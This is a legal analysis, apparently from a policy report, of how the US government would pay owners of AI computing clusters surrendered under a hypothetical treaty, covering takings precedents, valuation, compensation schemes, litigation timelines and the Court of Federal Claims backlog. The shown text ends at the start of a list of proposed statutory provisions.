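Compensation usually doesn't cover losses to a business that depended on the property. During the First World War, the Army took a family's farmland in Maryland for a weapons testing ground. The family grew and canned a special grade of corn that did unusually well on that land, and they could not find a suitable replacement. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court denied compensation for the lost business because the government had intended to take only the land. An AI startup would likewise be paid for its servers but not for the customers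 it lost or the model it could no longer finish.

An exception applies when the government takes over the business itself. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had occupied an Omaha laundry for several years and used it to wash soldiers' clothes. The company had no other plant, so it lost its customers. The Supreme Court required the government to pay for any loss in the value of those customer relationships because it had temporarily taken the company's whole operation. A cloud company might cite this case if officials seized its data center and ran it. Moving a cluster into storage would be much closer to *Mitchell*.

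Companies that rent computing power would be worse off than owners. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a valuable contract to buy steel below the market price, but the government requisitioned the mill's entire output. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated the contract, so the buyer got nothing. An AI developer that had reserved 10,000 chips from a cloud provider for three years could likewise lose the use of them without compensation.

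Congress cannot avoid these questions by setting a final price. In the 1880s it decided to acquire a lock and dam from a company on the Monongahela River in Pennsylvania, and ordered that the price not include the company's right to charge tolls. The Supreme Court rejected that exclusion in *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), holding that Congress may decide what property the public needs, but courts decide what compensation the Constitution requires.

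A price schedule for chips could therefore serve as an offer that an owner could accept or challenge, but it could not bind an owner to less than just compensation. Congress would repeat its mistake on the Monongahela if it told courts to value a cluster as scrap metal, or to ignore what buyers would have paid to train AI models on it. The government would have a better argument for a lower valuation if training on the cluster had already become illegal for reasons unrelated to the taking.

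### Before or after the ban?

Suppose a company owns 1,024 H100s. The figure that Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s implies a 2025 price of about $31,250 each, which makes the company's chips worth $32 million. Then the treaty bans large training runs and private clusters, and the market price falls by 90 percent. The company will say that it lost $32 million, but the government will offer $3.2 million, the chips' value on the day it collects them.

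The Supreme Court has usually dealt with this problem when the government's plans pushed prices up. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the government needed land in California to relocate a railroad line because of the Shasta Dam. Land prices had risen since it committed itself to the project, but the owners could not collect the increase because their land had probably been part of the project from the beginning. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the government had requisitioned a tugboat when its own wartime demand had made tugs scarce. The Court refused to make it pay for the value added by that demand.

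Chip owners would ask for the same rule in reverse, and *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961) would support them. The Court said there that compensation should disregard any fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking. Otherwise, a government could announce a seizure, wait for the market to collapse, and pay the reduced price.

The government would answer that the ban on training, not the planned surrender, had lowered the price. It could rely on *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), in which the Army had requisitioned a company's black pepper during World War II. The company had hoped to keep the pepper until price controls ended and sell it for much more. The Supreme Court held that the legal ceiling price was just compensation, even though the government had set it. A court could similarly decide that nobody would pay $31,250 for a chip that nobody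 could lawfully use for frontier training.

Owners have the stronger argument if one statute both bans the clusters and collects them. The price controls applied to the whole economy and aimed to limit inflation, while banning the clusters and collecting the chips would be parts of the same treaty plan. The government's argument would be stronger if Congress had restricted large training runs several years earlier, because the lower price would by then be the ordinary market price. It would also be stronger if much of the fall in price came from bans in other countries. An American court would then have to decide whether the "project" was the surrender law or the entire treaty, and none of these cases resolves that question.

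A ruling for the owners would be odd because companies that kept their monitored data centers would suffer the same 90 percent loss on their chips and, under the gold mine case, might get nothing for it. A university that had to surrender 1,024 chips could receive $32 million, while a cloud company with a hundred times as many absorbed a loss of almost $2.9 billion. A judge might hesitate to read the Constitution that way, but the Supreme Court already accepted in *Horne* that a seizure and a regulation can cause the same loss and have different consequences.

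The price might not fall by as much as 90 percent. Under the draft treaty, private owners could still keep up to 16 H100s together, so the company's chips could in theory have gone to 64 separate buyers. Demand from small users would set a minimum price, although larger owners selling many chips at once would push it down. Congress could also avoid the dispute by promising to pay the market price from a date before the treaty affected it. The Constitution sets only the minimum compensation, so Congress may pay more.

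### The national bill

Ordinary depreciation would lower the government's costs even if courts ignored the ban. Chips wear out and lose value when better ones appear, and an owner would have taken that loss even without a treaty. The table assumes, for illustration, that H100s have lost 40 percent of their 2025 price by the time of the surrender.

| Valuation | One H100 | 1,024 H100s | One million H100s |
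|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 price | $31,250 | $32 million | $31.3 billion |
| After 40 percent depreciation | $18,750 | $19.2 million | $18.8 billion |
| 2025 price, less 90 percent for the ban | $3,125 | $3.2 million | $3.1 billion |
| After depreciation and the ban | $1,875 | $1.9 million | $1.9 billion |

The national bill would depend more on which chips the government takes than on how many the country has. Suppose American owners have computing power equal to ten million H100s, and 5 percent of it is in clusters that the government must collect. At the 2025 price, those clusters would cost about $15.6 billion. If courts also decided that monitoring the rest amounted to taking it entirely, the bill would exceed $312 billion. These totals are rough, because the real number of chips would have to come from the treaty's inventory, and newer chips generally provide more computing power for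 the money. The government would still fight hardest over whether monitoring counts as a taking, because most of the chips would be monitored rather than collected.

The government would probably owe less for relocated chips than these figures suggest, because their owners would keep title and some use. A court would compare the cluster's value before and after the move. If relocation reduced the value of the $32 million cluster by a fifth, the government would owe $6.4 million.

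Claims for intellectual property could add to the total. Slide Fire is also seeking payment for ten patents, a trademark and a copyright that it says the ban made "effectively useless". Smith has not decided whether the company will win, but he allowed the claim to proceed because patents are property under the Takings Clause and the ban had allegedly destroyed all their value until the Supreme Court struck it down. An AI developer could make the same claim for patents or trade secrets that were useful only for very large training runs, even if the government took none of its chips. A total loss would be hard to prove, because most techniques for large training runs would still have some use in smaller systems. If a developer did prove one, the court would have to value something with no market price, and the amount could be larger than the price of the hardware.

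## How have earlier statutes paid owners, and where did the schemes fail?

Since the First World War, Congress has usually paid for requisitioned goods in two steps. An official sets a price and pays at least part of it, and an owner who wants more can sue for the rest. Owners have fared worse when Congress sent them to a special tribunal instead of the Court of Federal Claims, or set aside a fixed sum that ran out.

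### Part payment, then a lawsuit

Section 10 of the Lever Act of 1917 let President Woodrow Wilson requisition food, fuel and other supplies for the armed forces. He decided what they were worth and paid owners that amount if they accepted it. Owners who rejected his figure received 75 percent of it and could sue for enough more to reach just compensation, according to the text in the Supreme Court's *Houston Coal Co. v. United States* (1923).

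The Requisition Act of 1941 (*To authorize the President of the United States to requisition property*) cut the advance payment to 50 percent. Section 171 of the Atomic Energy Act, codified as *Just compensation for requisitioned property*, returned it to 75 percent. A law for requisitioning ships, quoted in *Toronto, Hamilton & Buffalo Nav. Co. v. United States*, also set it at 75 percent. The table adds the patent law discussed below, which works differently.

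| Law | Who sets the first price | Advance if the owner rejects it | Where the owner sues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever Act, section 10 (1917) | The president | 75 percent | District court |
| Requisition Act (1941) | The president | 50 percent | Court of Claims or a district court |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 171 | The nuclear commission | 75 percent | Court of Federal Claims or the owner's home district court |
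| Patent law, 28 U.S.C. § 1498 | Nobody before the suit | None | Court of Federal Claims |

None of these laws gives a date by which the money must arrive. The ship law comes closest, with "as soon as practicable".

The advance is a share of the government's estimate, so a low estimate also means a low advance. Suppose an official values a cluster of 1,024 H100s at $20 million and the owner thinks it is worth $32 million. The owner can accept the $20 million, or refuse it, receive $15 million under the 1917 rule or $10 million under the 1941 rule, and wait for a court to award the rest. A startup with a loan to repay might well accept the $20 million.

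In March 1943, officials used the Requisition Act to take 86 tons of scrap and some machinery to process it. The government offered $9,113 and the owner claimed $47,012, according to Chief Judge Jones of the Court of Claims. Half the offer would have been less than a tenth of the claim. Jones became chief judge in 1947, so the owner waited at least four years for his opinion.

The Supreme Court eased the pressure on owners under the Lever Act by letting them keep everything the government offered and still sue for more. The Navy had taken coal from Houston Coal and paid $4 a ton, all it thought the coal was worth. The company took the money under protest and sued for more. The trial court dismissed the case because section 10 mentioned suits only by owners who had received 75 percent. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that Congress must have meant to protect owners completely.

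The Lever Act also sent owners to different courts depending on which section officials had used, and some went to the wrong one. One company held cotton linters, short fibers used in mattresses and smokeless powder, when the government announced in May 1918 that it was requisitioning all linters. The company rejected the price, and the war ended before anyone collected the goods. The government then released its claim, the market price fell, and the company lost $11,744.

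United States Bedding sued in the Court of Claims. It lost in the Supreme Court in *United States Bedding Co. v. United States* (1925), partly because claims under section 10 belonged in a district court. The justices did not decide whether an owner who had kept its goods could have recovered anything in a district court. A company could suffer the same kind of loss if the government ordered it to hold a cluster for collection and the treaty then collapsed.

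The 1941 law was much gentler than a chip surrender law would be. The president could use it only if the need was immediate and he had tried every other way to get the property on reasonable terms. He could not take machinery that an operating business was using and needed, an exception that would have protected nearly every working AI cluster. The government also had to let owners buy their property back at fair value when it was no longer needed, and by the end of 1943 at the latest.

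Title II of the Defense Production Act gave the president a similar requisition power in 1950, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. For land and buildings, Title II required condemnation proceedings in court. To defend Truman's decision not to use the law, government lawyers in *Youngstown* called this procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Officials would be similarly tempted to bypass a surrender law if its payment procedure were too slow for the treaty's deadline.

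### Patents: money instead of an injunction

Patent owners once had a realistic chance of getting an injunction against government use of their inventions. The German arms maker Krupp sued General William Crozier, the Army's chief of ordnance, to stop him from making guns that allegedly used its inventions. In 1910, while the case was pending, Congress let patent owners sue the United States for reasonable compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Crozier v. Krupp* (1912) that this remedy ruled out an injunction. It read the new law as letting the government take a license to the patent, with payment assured.

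Congress extended the rule to government contractors in 1918. Its modern version, § 1498, entitles the owner to "reasonable and entire compensation" from the United States. The law firm Knobbe Martens (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Federal Circuit applied it to a company that had built the *Ingenuity* Mars helicopter for NASA. The people who said the helicopter infringed their patent had to sue the government for compensation because they could not recover from the company.

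A surrender law could protect the companies that run monitored facilities in the same way. Without that protection, a former owner might sue the company holding its chips and ask a judge to order their return. The patent comparison is imperfect because Krupp could keep using its inventions after the Army copied them, while a chip owner would lose the chips. But the reasoning in *Crozier* still applies, since courts have also refused injunctions to owners who lost physical property.

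The statute is also the only route for these claims. On June 8, 2026, the Federal Circuit rejected a computer scientist's separate takings claim over copyrighted work, according to Mealey's *Federal Circuit* (2026). Copyright owners have to use the part of § 1498 that covers them. This does little harm to an owner with a good claim, because the same court hears both kinds of claim and the statute promises full payment, but other exclusive schemes offer less.

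### Schemes that displace the Tucker Act

Musser (2026), a law student, argues in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that AI laws should include a way for companies to claim compensation. The article deals with laws that make developers disclose trade secrets, not with hardware. It contrasts *Philip Morris*, in which the state offered the tobacco companies no way to get paid, with the arbitration procedure in *Monsanto*. Musser expects such a procedure to make courts less likely to strike down a whole law or second-guess the price in a particular case.

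The first benefit matters most for state laws, because owners can already seek compensation for federal takings under the Tucker Act. The second is doubtful for federal takings, because judges make the final decision on just compensation. A procedure would still get money to chip owners sooner. But courts may decide that a detailed federal procedure has replaced the Tucker Act, a risk Musser does not discuss.

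In *Horne* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the law regulating raisin handlers had withdrawn the Tucker Act remedy for a handler's takings claim, although the law did not say so. The Court reasoned that the law provided a "comprehensive remedial scheme" because it let handlers challenge the government's demands before the Department of Agriculture and then in a district court. The Court therefore rejected the government's argument that the Hornes' claim was premature because they could sue for money later.

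This is hard to reconcile with the "unambiguous intention" that *Preseault* requires. The cases seem to differ because the trails law in *Preseault* offered landowners no other way to claim compensation, while the raisin law had its own complete system. Courts decide whether a scheme displaces the Tucker Act by looking at the statute's purpose, its whole text and its provisions for judicial review. Echeverria called the raisin law a relatively rare example of a scheme that does, but the Federal Circuit has since found another in communications law.

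In 1996, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) awarded Alpine PCS licenses to use radio frequencies. The company missed its payments in 2002, which automatically canceled the licenses, as the Federal Circuit's *Alpine PCS, Inc. v. United States* explains. Alpine challenged the cancellation before the FCC and the D.C. Circuit, and in 2016 it sued for compensation. The Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal of that suit on January 2, 2018. According to Justia's *Alpine PCS, Inc. v. United States* (2018), the court reasoned that Alpine could have raised the takings claim through the communications law's procedure and might have received just compensation there.

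The Federal Circuit applied the same reasoning in *Sandwich Isles Communications v. United States* (2021) to a telephone company that called a cut in its subsidies a taking. But the court limited that reasoning in *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States* (2026), which is not binding precedent. Ligado holds an FCC license and says the Defense Department took its frequencies by using them. Because Ligado accepted everything the FCC had decided, the FCC's review procedure did not displace its claim. The court sent the case back for more argument on whether the license is property.

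A chip law could easily fall on the wrong side of that line. Suppose an agency set the price of each cluster by order, and the law sent all challenges to the agency's orders to a court of appeals. An owner who sued for more money would in effect be challenging the order, much as Sandwich Isles did. A provision meant to keep collection on schedule might therefore keep the owner out of the Court of Federal Claims. If the appeals court could not award the full value either, the owner would have a good argument for an injunction.

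Filing with a claims board can also end a lawsuit already under way. In *United States v. Wheelock Bros., Inc.* (1951), a trucking company had sued the government for temporarily seizing its business during wartime. Congress then created a commission for such claims, and the company filed there too. The Supreme Court held that this filing took away the Court of Claims' power to decide the case.

### A law that made companies remove hardware

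The closest modern parallel to chip surrender is the FCC's "rip and replace" program. A 2020 law required telecommunications companies to remove and dispose of equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, and let smaller companies apply to the FCC for the cost of replacing it. The companies owned the equipment, and the government justified the program on national security grounds.

SI Wireless sued for $157 million over the program. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Equipment Removal Lawsuit Gets Tossed by Claims Court* (2026) reports that Judge Eric Bruggink dismissed the case on May 13, 2026, because it belonged in another court. Two months later, a second Court of Federal Claims judge agreed in *PTA-FLA, Inc. v. United States* (2026).

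PTA-FLA had a weak claim. It wanted almost $274 million to rebuild a network that the FCC found it had stopped running in 2014. But the judge would have lacked jurisdiction even if the company had qualified, because the 2020 law required the FCC to enforce that law as though the older Communications Act were part of it. This requirement brought in the older act's rules on where to sue. Congress could repeat this mistake if it borrows an existing agency's enforcement powers for a chip law without checking which other provisions come with them.

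The judge also faulted PTA-FLA for suing before the full FCC had ruled on its appeal. The company filed that appeal in February 2024, and the FCC still had not decided it when the judge ruled in July 2026. A chip owner waiting that long for an agency decision could easily argue that its remedy was inadequate.

Neither company claimed a taking, but *Sandwich Isles* suggests that calling the claims takings would not have helped if they still challenged the FCC's decisions. An express clause preserving Tucker Act suits, or a grant of jurisdiction like the one in the chemical weapons law, would avoid this problem.

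### The Marshall Islands settlement

The worst outcome for owners came from a scheme that replaced the courts and then ran short of money. Between 1946 and 1958, the United States exploded 66 nuclear weapons at Bikini and Enewetak, two atolls in the Marshall Islands, and moved the residents. In 1981 and 1982, about 5,000 islanders filed 14 suits in the Court of Claims. They sought damages ranging from $450 million to $600 million, according to the Claims Court's *Juda v. United States*. The court initially let many of the claims proceed, including the Bikini islanders' takings claim.

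The United States and the Marshall Islands then settled all the claims in a compact, which Congress enacted in 1986. The United States accepted responsibility for the damage and paid $150 million into a permanent fund. A new tribunal would decide individual claims. The agreement ended the pending lawsuits and barred every American court from hearing new ones.

The islanders argued that Congress could not close the courts without first showing that the fund would pay enough. They pointed out that the Tucker Act had remained available in earlier cases upholding alternative schemes, including the railroad case and *Dames & Moore*. Judge Kenneth Harkins dismissed their suits in November 1987. Under the Supreme Court's old test from *Cherokee Nation*, a way to get compensation had to be reasonable, certain and adequate. Harkins found that the settlement was "reasonable" and "certain". He thought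 nobody could yet tell whether it was adequate, and that no court could consider the question until the procedure "has run its course".

The Federal Circuit affirmed in the Enewetak islanders' case in December 1988. The U.S. Department of Justice, defending that ruling, quoted the judges as saying they should not step in on "mere speculation" that the money might fall short. The judges also said that an alternative procedure does not always need a Tucker Act fallback to be constitutional.

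The speculation was well founded. Over the first 15 years, the agreement scheduled $183.75 million for the local councils of four atolls, $45.75 million for the tribunal's awards, and $33 million for health care and monitoring. The $150 million fund was supposed to cover these payments from its investment earnings and still exist at the end. After that, the U.S. Department of Justice expected at least 75 percent of the yearly earnings, or $13.5 million, to go to awards. That implies total earnings of $18 million a year, a 12 percent return.

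In 2001 the tribunal awarded the people of Bikini about $563 million, but it paid them only about $2.3 million, less than half of one percent, before the money ran out. They sued again because the procedure was complete. The Federal Circuit held in 2009 that the settlement still barred the claim, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

Government lawyers could cite these rulings to defend a chip law that sent owners to a special tribunal and barred all other suits. But the islanders' government had settled their claims with the United States, and the islanders had approved the compact in a vote. No foreign government would have settled an American company's claim for its chips. The rulings are also in tension with *Knick*, in which Roberts relied on owners being able to get complete relief through the Tucker Act. Before the handover, when an injunction could still help,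 a district judge who knew what happened to the Bikini award would have good reason to doubt that a closed fund was adequate.

### When the money runs out

A limited appropriation can leave owners underpaid even if Congress means to pay everyone. Congress appropriated $1.9 billion for rip and replace, but the program's costs came to about $4.98 billion (FCC, 2024). In July 2022 the agency announced that it would divide the available money among companies with two million or fewer customers, covering about 39.5 percent of each company's costs (Fierce Network, *FCC can only fund 39.5% of Huawei rip and replace costs*). At that rate, the owner of a $32 million cluster would receive $12.6 million.

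Congress authorized more money in December 2024, a later FCC report notes. The agency borrowed $3.08 billion from the Treasury in March 2025 and had repaid it by September 2026, after a sale of radio frequencies that June (FCC, 2026). The gap lasted more than two and a half years, during which companies told the agency that the shortage was making it hard to finish removing the equipment. Chip owners delayed that long would miss the treaty's deadline by many times its length.

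The wording of a compensation clause can protect owners from such a shortage. *Maine Community Health Options* (2020) concerned a program meant to cover some of the losses of health insurers on the government's online exchange. The statute said the government "shall pay" them according to a formula, but Congress did not provide enough money. The Supreme Court held that the insurers could sue for the rest under the Tucker Act, because a small appropriation limits what officials can spend but does not cancel the government's debt.

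In *112 Genesee Street, LLC v. United States*, the Federal Circuit extended that reasoning to pandemic grants for restaurants. Congress appropriated $28.6 billion and ordered the Small Business Administration to award grants in the order it received applications. The agency instead paid applications in the order it finished processing them, so more than 300 businesses that applied on the first day got nothing. The money was gone by the time they sued. The court reasoned that "shall award" created a right to payment just as "shall pay" did, and that the program compensated businesses for losses they had already suffered. Its February 4, 2026 decision let the suit continue, but the restaurants have not yet won any money.

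The decision is less helpful to an owner who applies after the money runs out, because the restaurants' grants would have fit within the appropriation if the agency had followed the law. The Federal Circuit also listed wording that limits what the government owes, usually "subject to the availability of appropriations". In an earlier case about diseased citrus trees, a direction to pay growers with $58 million capped the total at that amount. The restaurant law provided its $28.6 billion "in addition to amounts otherwise available", which the judges found too ambiguous to work as a cap.

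A clause promising to pay for chips already surrendered would fit *Maine* well. Yearly payments to a company that hosts inspectors might not, especially if the company had to keep meeting conditions to receive them. Courts sometimes treat disputes over such payments as requests to manage a continuing relationship, which belong in a district court. An elaborate appeals procedure could also undermine the clause, because *Maine* does not apply if a statute has its own detailed remedies.

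Even a clear promise of compensation does not supply the money. The Judgment Fund pays only at the end of a lawsuit, so it cannot pay an advance to an owner who has just handed over a cluster. An advance requires an appropriation, and if that money runs out, the owner has to sue. Owners who win takings claims receive interest for the delay, but those who sue over an unpaid statutory promise normally do not unless Congress provides for it.

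A cap would affect some owners much more than others. Under *Preseault*, a company whose chips the government took outright could still sue for their full value under the Constitution. A company whose data center stayed in place under monitoring might have no takings claim, so the statute could be its only source of payment. If the clause said "subject to the availability of appropriations", that company would have no right to payment once the appropriated money ran out.

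## Which compensation design causes the least delay?

A statute that pays owners through its own scheme and also lets them sue in the Court of Federal Claims would probably cause the least delay overall. A statute that said nothing about payment would protect the handover from injunctions almost as well, but owners could wait years for any money. The riskiest choice is an exclusive scheme that bars owners from suing in the Court of Federal Claims, because they could then argue that no court can award them full value.

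Officials may have to finish a procedure, such as setting a price, before they can remove any chips, and a court may then block the handover. These delays mainly hurt the government, which has to meet the treaty deadline. Once the chips are gone, the owner has to wait for payment, although the Treasury normally owes interest for that wait. No court has ruled on a chip surrender law, so the table gives estimates based on earlier cases.

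| Statute | Delay before removal | Delay in handover | Delay in payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent on compensation | None | Up to about a month if a judge issues a restraining order | Years, with nothing paid until a settlement or judgment |
| Exclusive scheme | Possibly months, if a tribunal must set the price first | Possibly longer than the treaty's 120 days | Months if the fund is large enough, but full payment may never come |
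| Scheme plus a right to sue | None, if the law puts removal before valuation | Up to about a month, with fewer arguments for an order | Weeks for the advance, years for any disputed balance |

### A lawsuit inside the 120 days

The education grant dispute of 2025 gives a realistic timetable for an emergency lawsuit. Eight states sued on March 6, after the Department of Education canceled teacher-training grants. The district judge issued a temporary restraining order four days later and extended it once, according to the opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Education v. California* (2025). The justices suspended the order 29 days after the states sued. The table applies the same intervals to a chip owner who sues on Day 30 of the treaty's 120 days.

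| Step | Education grants | Chip lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff sues | March 6 | Day 30 |
| Judge issues a restraining order for 14 days | March 10 | Day 34 |
| Judge extends it for 14 more | March 24 | Day 48 |
| Government applies to the Supreme Court | March 26 | Day 50 |
| Judge holds a hearing on a preliminary injunction | March 28 | Day 52 |
| Supreme Court suspends the order | April 4 | Day 59 |
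| Restraining order would have expired | April 7 | Day 62 |

The government would still have 61 days to collect the chips. But if the owner sued on Day 91, the Supreme Court's ruling would arrive on Day 120. If officials then needed two weeks to move the cluster, any suit filed after Day 77 could put the United States in breach even if the government won. Officials could reduce that risk by sending every collection order in the first few weeks. An owner who received an order on Day 10 and sued on Day 90 would have trouble convincing a judge that the matter was urgent.

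The government cannot count on such a quick appeal. Higher courts usually do not review temporary restraining orders, because the orders expire so soon. The Supreme Court made an exception because it thought this order worked much like a preliminary injunction. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the order had only three days left, and four of the nine justices would have left it in place. Congress could avoid the problem by allowing an immediate appeal from any order that delayed a surrender.

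The majority's reasons for suspending the order would help the government under some designs more than others. The states had said they could afford to keep their programs running, and if they won, they could recover the money in another lawsuit. Under a silent statute, the government could argue much the same about a large cloud company and cite the railroad case, *Monsanto* and *Knick*. A judge familiar with those cases might refuse to issue any order. But the owner could still raise the gaps that arise from the treaty, and a startup could say it would run out of money before the Court of Federal Claims paid it. A judge who wanted time to consider those arguments might well issue a restraining order, but a preliminary injunction that survived an emergency appeal is much less likely.

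If the scheme were exclusive, the government could not argue that the owner could recover any shortfall elsewhere. It would have to prove that the scheme itself was adequate, possibly before the scheme had paid anyone. The Marshall Islands rulings would help the government, though the owner could point to the largely unpaid Bikini award. If the judge issued a preliminary injunction on Day 62, when the restraining order expired, and the appeal took as long as in the railroad case, the government would win on Day 236, almost four months after the deadline.

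Under a combined statute, the government could cite the same precedents as under a silent one, and the owner would have fewer arguments. Congress would have used the text to close the treaty gaps, and the startup would have an advance to cover its expenses. The owner could still claim that officials had exceeded their authority or retaliated against its speech. No compensation design prevents a judge from pausing a surrender for two weeks to consider such claims.

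### How many owners would one injunction protect?

Before 2025, district judges often blocked federal policies nationwide, even when only a few people had sued. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), a case about President Trump's order on birthright citizenship, the U.S. Supreme Court held six to three that these universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. A judge may give complete relief to the plaintiffs who have standing to sue, but may not go further to protect everyone else.

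If one university won an injunction against a surrender law, officials would therefore have to leave its cluster alone but could keep collecting other owners' chips. The United States would still be breaching the draft treaty, but one uncollected cluster with a known location and owner would be much easier to explain to China than a nationwide halt to collection.

AILA, an association of immigration lawyers, quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, which uses a similar example. She warned that a future administration might try to seize firearms from law-abiding citizens, and that courts could not fully block even a plainly unlawful policy without "cumbersome class-action litigation".

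Class actions have turned out to be less cumbersome than that suggests. In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. All the justices agreed that judges can still use injunctions to protect a class, perhaps even a nationwide one, according to Notice & Comment. A federal court in New Hampshire certified a nationwide class on July 10, 2025, according to the online guide *Trump v CASA*. That was 13 days after the Supreme Court ruled. Stanford Law School's *Trump v. CASA and the Future of the Universal Injunction* points out that the justices did not disturb judges' power to protect a proposed class before certifying it, so a judge may not need to wait for certification.

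The same article cites Justice Brett Kavanaugh's statement that plaintiffs suing under the Administrative Procedure Act can also ask a court to preliminarily set aside a new agency rule, which could suspend the rule for everyone. Bernabe (2026), in *Trump v. CASA, Inc. and the Future of Nationwide Injunctions*, doubts the decision will have much lasting influence, because plaintiffs can still seek nationwide relief through a class action or by arguing that they need it to get complete relief themselves.

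The compensation design would affect how easily chip owners could form a class, because class members need a legal question in common. If Congress closed the Court of Federal Claims to chip owners, they would all have the same complaint, and one judge could block the whole program by agreeing with it. Under a combined statute, a class would be harder to certify because most of the remaining complaints about money would be individual. One company might have a loan to repay, while another might dispute the condition of its servers.

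Congress could also make a surrender law less vulnerable to suspension by putting the size threshold and the duty to surrender in the statute, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover statutes. A class action carries a risk for owners too, since a final ruling for the government would generally bind every member of a certified class.

### The Medicare lawsuits

Drug companies spent three years trying to stop Medicare's drug price negotiation program, partly by arguing that it took their property, and no court halted it. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 required Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, to negotiate lower prices for some of its most expensive drugs. A manufacturer that refuses must pay a daily tax that starts at 186 percent of the drug's price and rises to 1,900 percent. It can avoid the tax by withdrawing all its drugs from two Medicare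 and Medicaid programs.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was the only one of nine plaintiffs to seek a preliminary injunction, according to Axios' *Conservative judge rejects pharma argument against Medicare negotiations* (2023). It asked on July 12, 2023, and a federal judge in Ohio refused on September 29, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Challengers to Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program Suffer Major Defeat*. The motion was based on due process, so the judge did not have to decide whether a taking would justify an injunction. The 79-day wait did not harm the government because the program continued in the meantime. The refusal came two days before the first companies had to agree to negotiate.

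Bristol Myers Squibb and Janssen did claim a taking, but they asked for a final judgment instead of an emergency order. They lost in the district court in April 2024 and again in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit in *Bristol Myers Squibb Co. v. Secretary* (2025). The first ten negotiated prices took effect on January 1, 2026, while the companies were still seeking review. On May 18, the Supreme Court declined to hear six manufacturers' appeals, and by then the government had won every ruling on the merits, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Turns Away First Wave of Negotiation Program Challenges* (2026).

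On August 24, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected another takings claim in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Kennedy* (2026). Two days later, the Fifth Circuit ruled against the industry's trade group, although that case concerned the separation of powers, due process and excessive fines (Law360, *5th Circ. Upholds Drug Negotiations In Blow To Big Pharma*). Patients For Affordable Drugs, a campaign group that supports the program, counted the Fifth Circuit ruling as the industry's 25th defeat (*PhRMA’s Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Challenge Rejected by Fifth Circuit*, 2026).

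The takings rulings would not help the government much against chip owners. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit found no physical taking because the drug companies could stop selling to Medicare and still sell their drugs privately. Judge Thomas Hardiman dissented because he thought the companies could not withdraw in time to avoid the tax. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia distinguished the raisin and copyright cases because the owners there had no comparable way out. Chip owners would be in the same position as the raisin growers, since the surrender law would apply to them whether or not they did business with the government.

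The companies have done better when they argued about the wording of the law. In August 2026, a federal appeals court sent part of Teva's case back to a lower court over how Medicare decides whether a generic drug is really on the market (Dunleavy, 2026, *Teva scores rare partial win in CMS price negotiation appeal*). In October, a judge held that Medicare could not negotiate the price of Botox because officials had misread an exclusion for products derived from human plasma (Law360, *Botox Exempt From Medicare Price Talks, Judge Rules*).

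Congress had tried to prevent some of this litigation by barring courts from reviewing which drugs the agency selected. Bullock (2026), in *From Constitutional Attack to Statutory Combat*, explains that the trial judge in Teva's case read the bar narrowly and let the company challenge the agency's general rules. A similar bar in a chip law might stop an owner from disputing a collection order but not the regulation behind it. Exemptions would also lead to litigation. If Congress excluded clusters used for medical research, for example, companies would have good reason to argue that their own work qualified, and a judge who agreed could let them keep their chips no matter how much compensation the law offered.

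### How long would owners wait for money?

The Court of Federal Claims has 16 judgeships, all occupied in early 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *United States Court of Federal Claims*. Senior judges, including Smith in the bump stock case, also hear cases. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Statistical Report for the Fiscal Year October 1, 2024-September 30, 2025* lists 5,403 cases pending on September 30, 2025, of which 3,402 were vaccine injury claims. Takings cases made up 1,063 of the remaining 2,001.

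Owners filed 106 takings cases that year, 74 percent more than the year before, and the court disposed of 105, according to the U.S. Courts' *Judicial Business 2025*. At that rate, the court would need about ten years to clear the takings cases already pending, even if nobody filed another. This estimate does not predict how long any one case will take, and the court's annual statistics give no average time to judgment. The bump stock owners, however, sued in 2019 and still had received no compensation in 2026.

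If 500 chip owners sued at once, the court would receive nearly five years' worth of new takings cases. Many would raise the same legal questions, so the judges could decide a few test cases first. The national compensation bill for collected clusters, roughly $15.6 billion, would be about 27 times the court's fiscal 2025 judgments for claimants, which totaled $579 million across all types of case, including settlements.

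Disputes over canceled grants may lengthen the wait. In September 2025, Jenner & Block lawyers Robbins, Henthorne and colleagues predicted a wave of them in the Court of Federal Claims (*Grant Terminations and Court of Federal Claims Litigation*, 2025). The court's figures for that fiscal year show no wave, with pending contract cases falling from 251 to 249. But those figures end less than six weeks after the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025) pushed more of these disputes toward the court. The Solar for All suits began soon afterward, according to Sabin Center's *Court of Federal Claims*. Robbins and colleagues expect some cases to last years, though they also write that the court's judge-supervised mediation helps parties settle sooner.

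An advance payment would greatly reduce the amount the owner had to wait for, though it would not shorten the lawsuit. Suppose the court awards the owner of 1,024 H100s the full $32 million four years after the surrender, with simple interest at 4 percent. If the government had paid nothing at surrender, the interest would be $5.12 million. If it had paid 75 percent of the $32 million at surrender, $8 million would remain unpaid, and the interest would fall to $1.28 million.

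That assumes the government's first estimate was right. The next table also shows what would happen if officials valued the cluster at only $20 million.

| Paid at surrender | Balance left open | Interest over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $32 million | $5.12 million |
| 75 percent of a $20 million estimate | $17 million | $2.72 million |
| All of a $20 million estimate | $12 million | $1.92 million |
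| 75 percent of a $32 million estimate | $8 million | $1.28 million |

The Treasury would not save the whole difference, because it would have to pay the advance four years earlier and would probably borrow the money. The owner gains more, because $24 million at surrender could pay off a startup's loan on the chips.

### What the combined statute would need

Six provisions would do most of the work:

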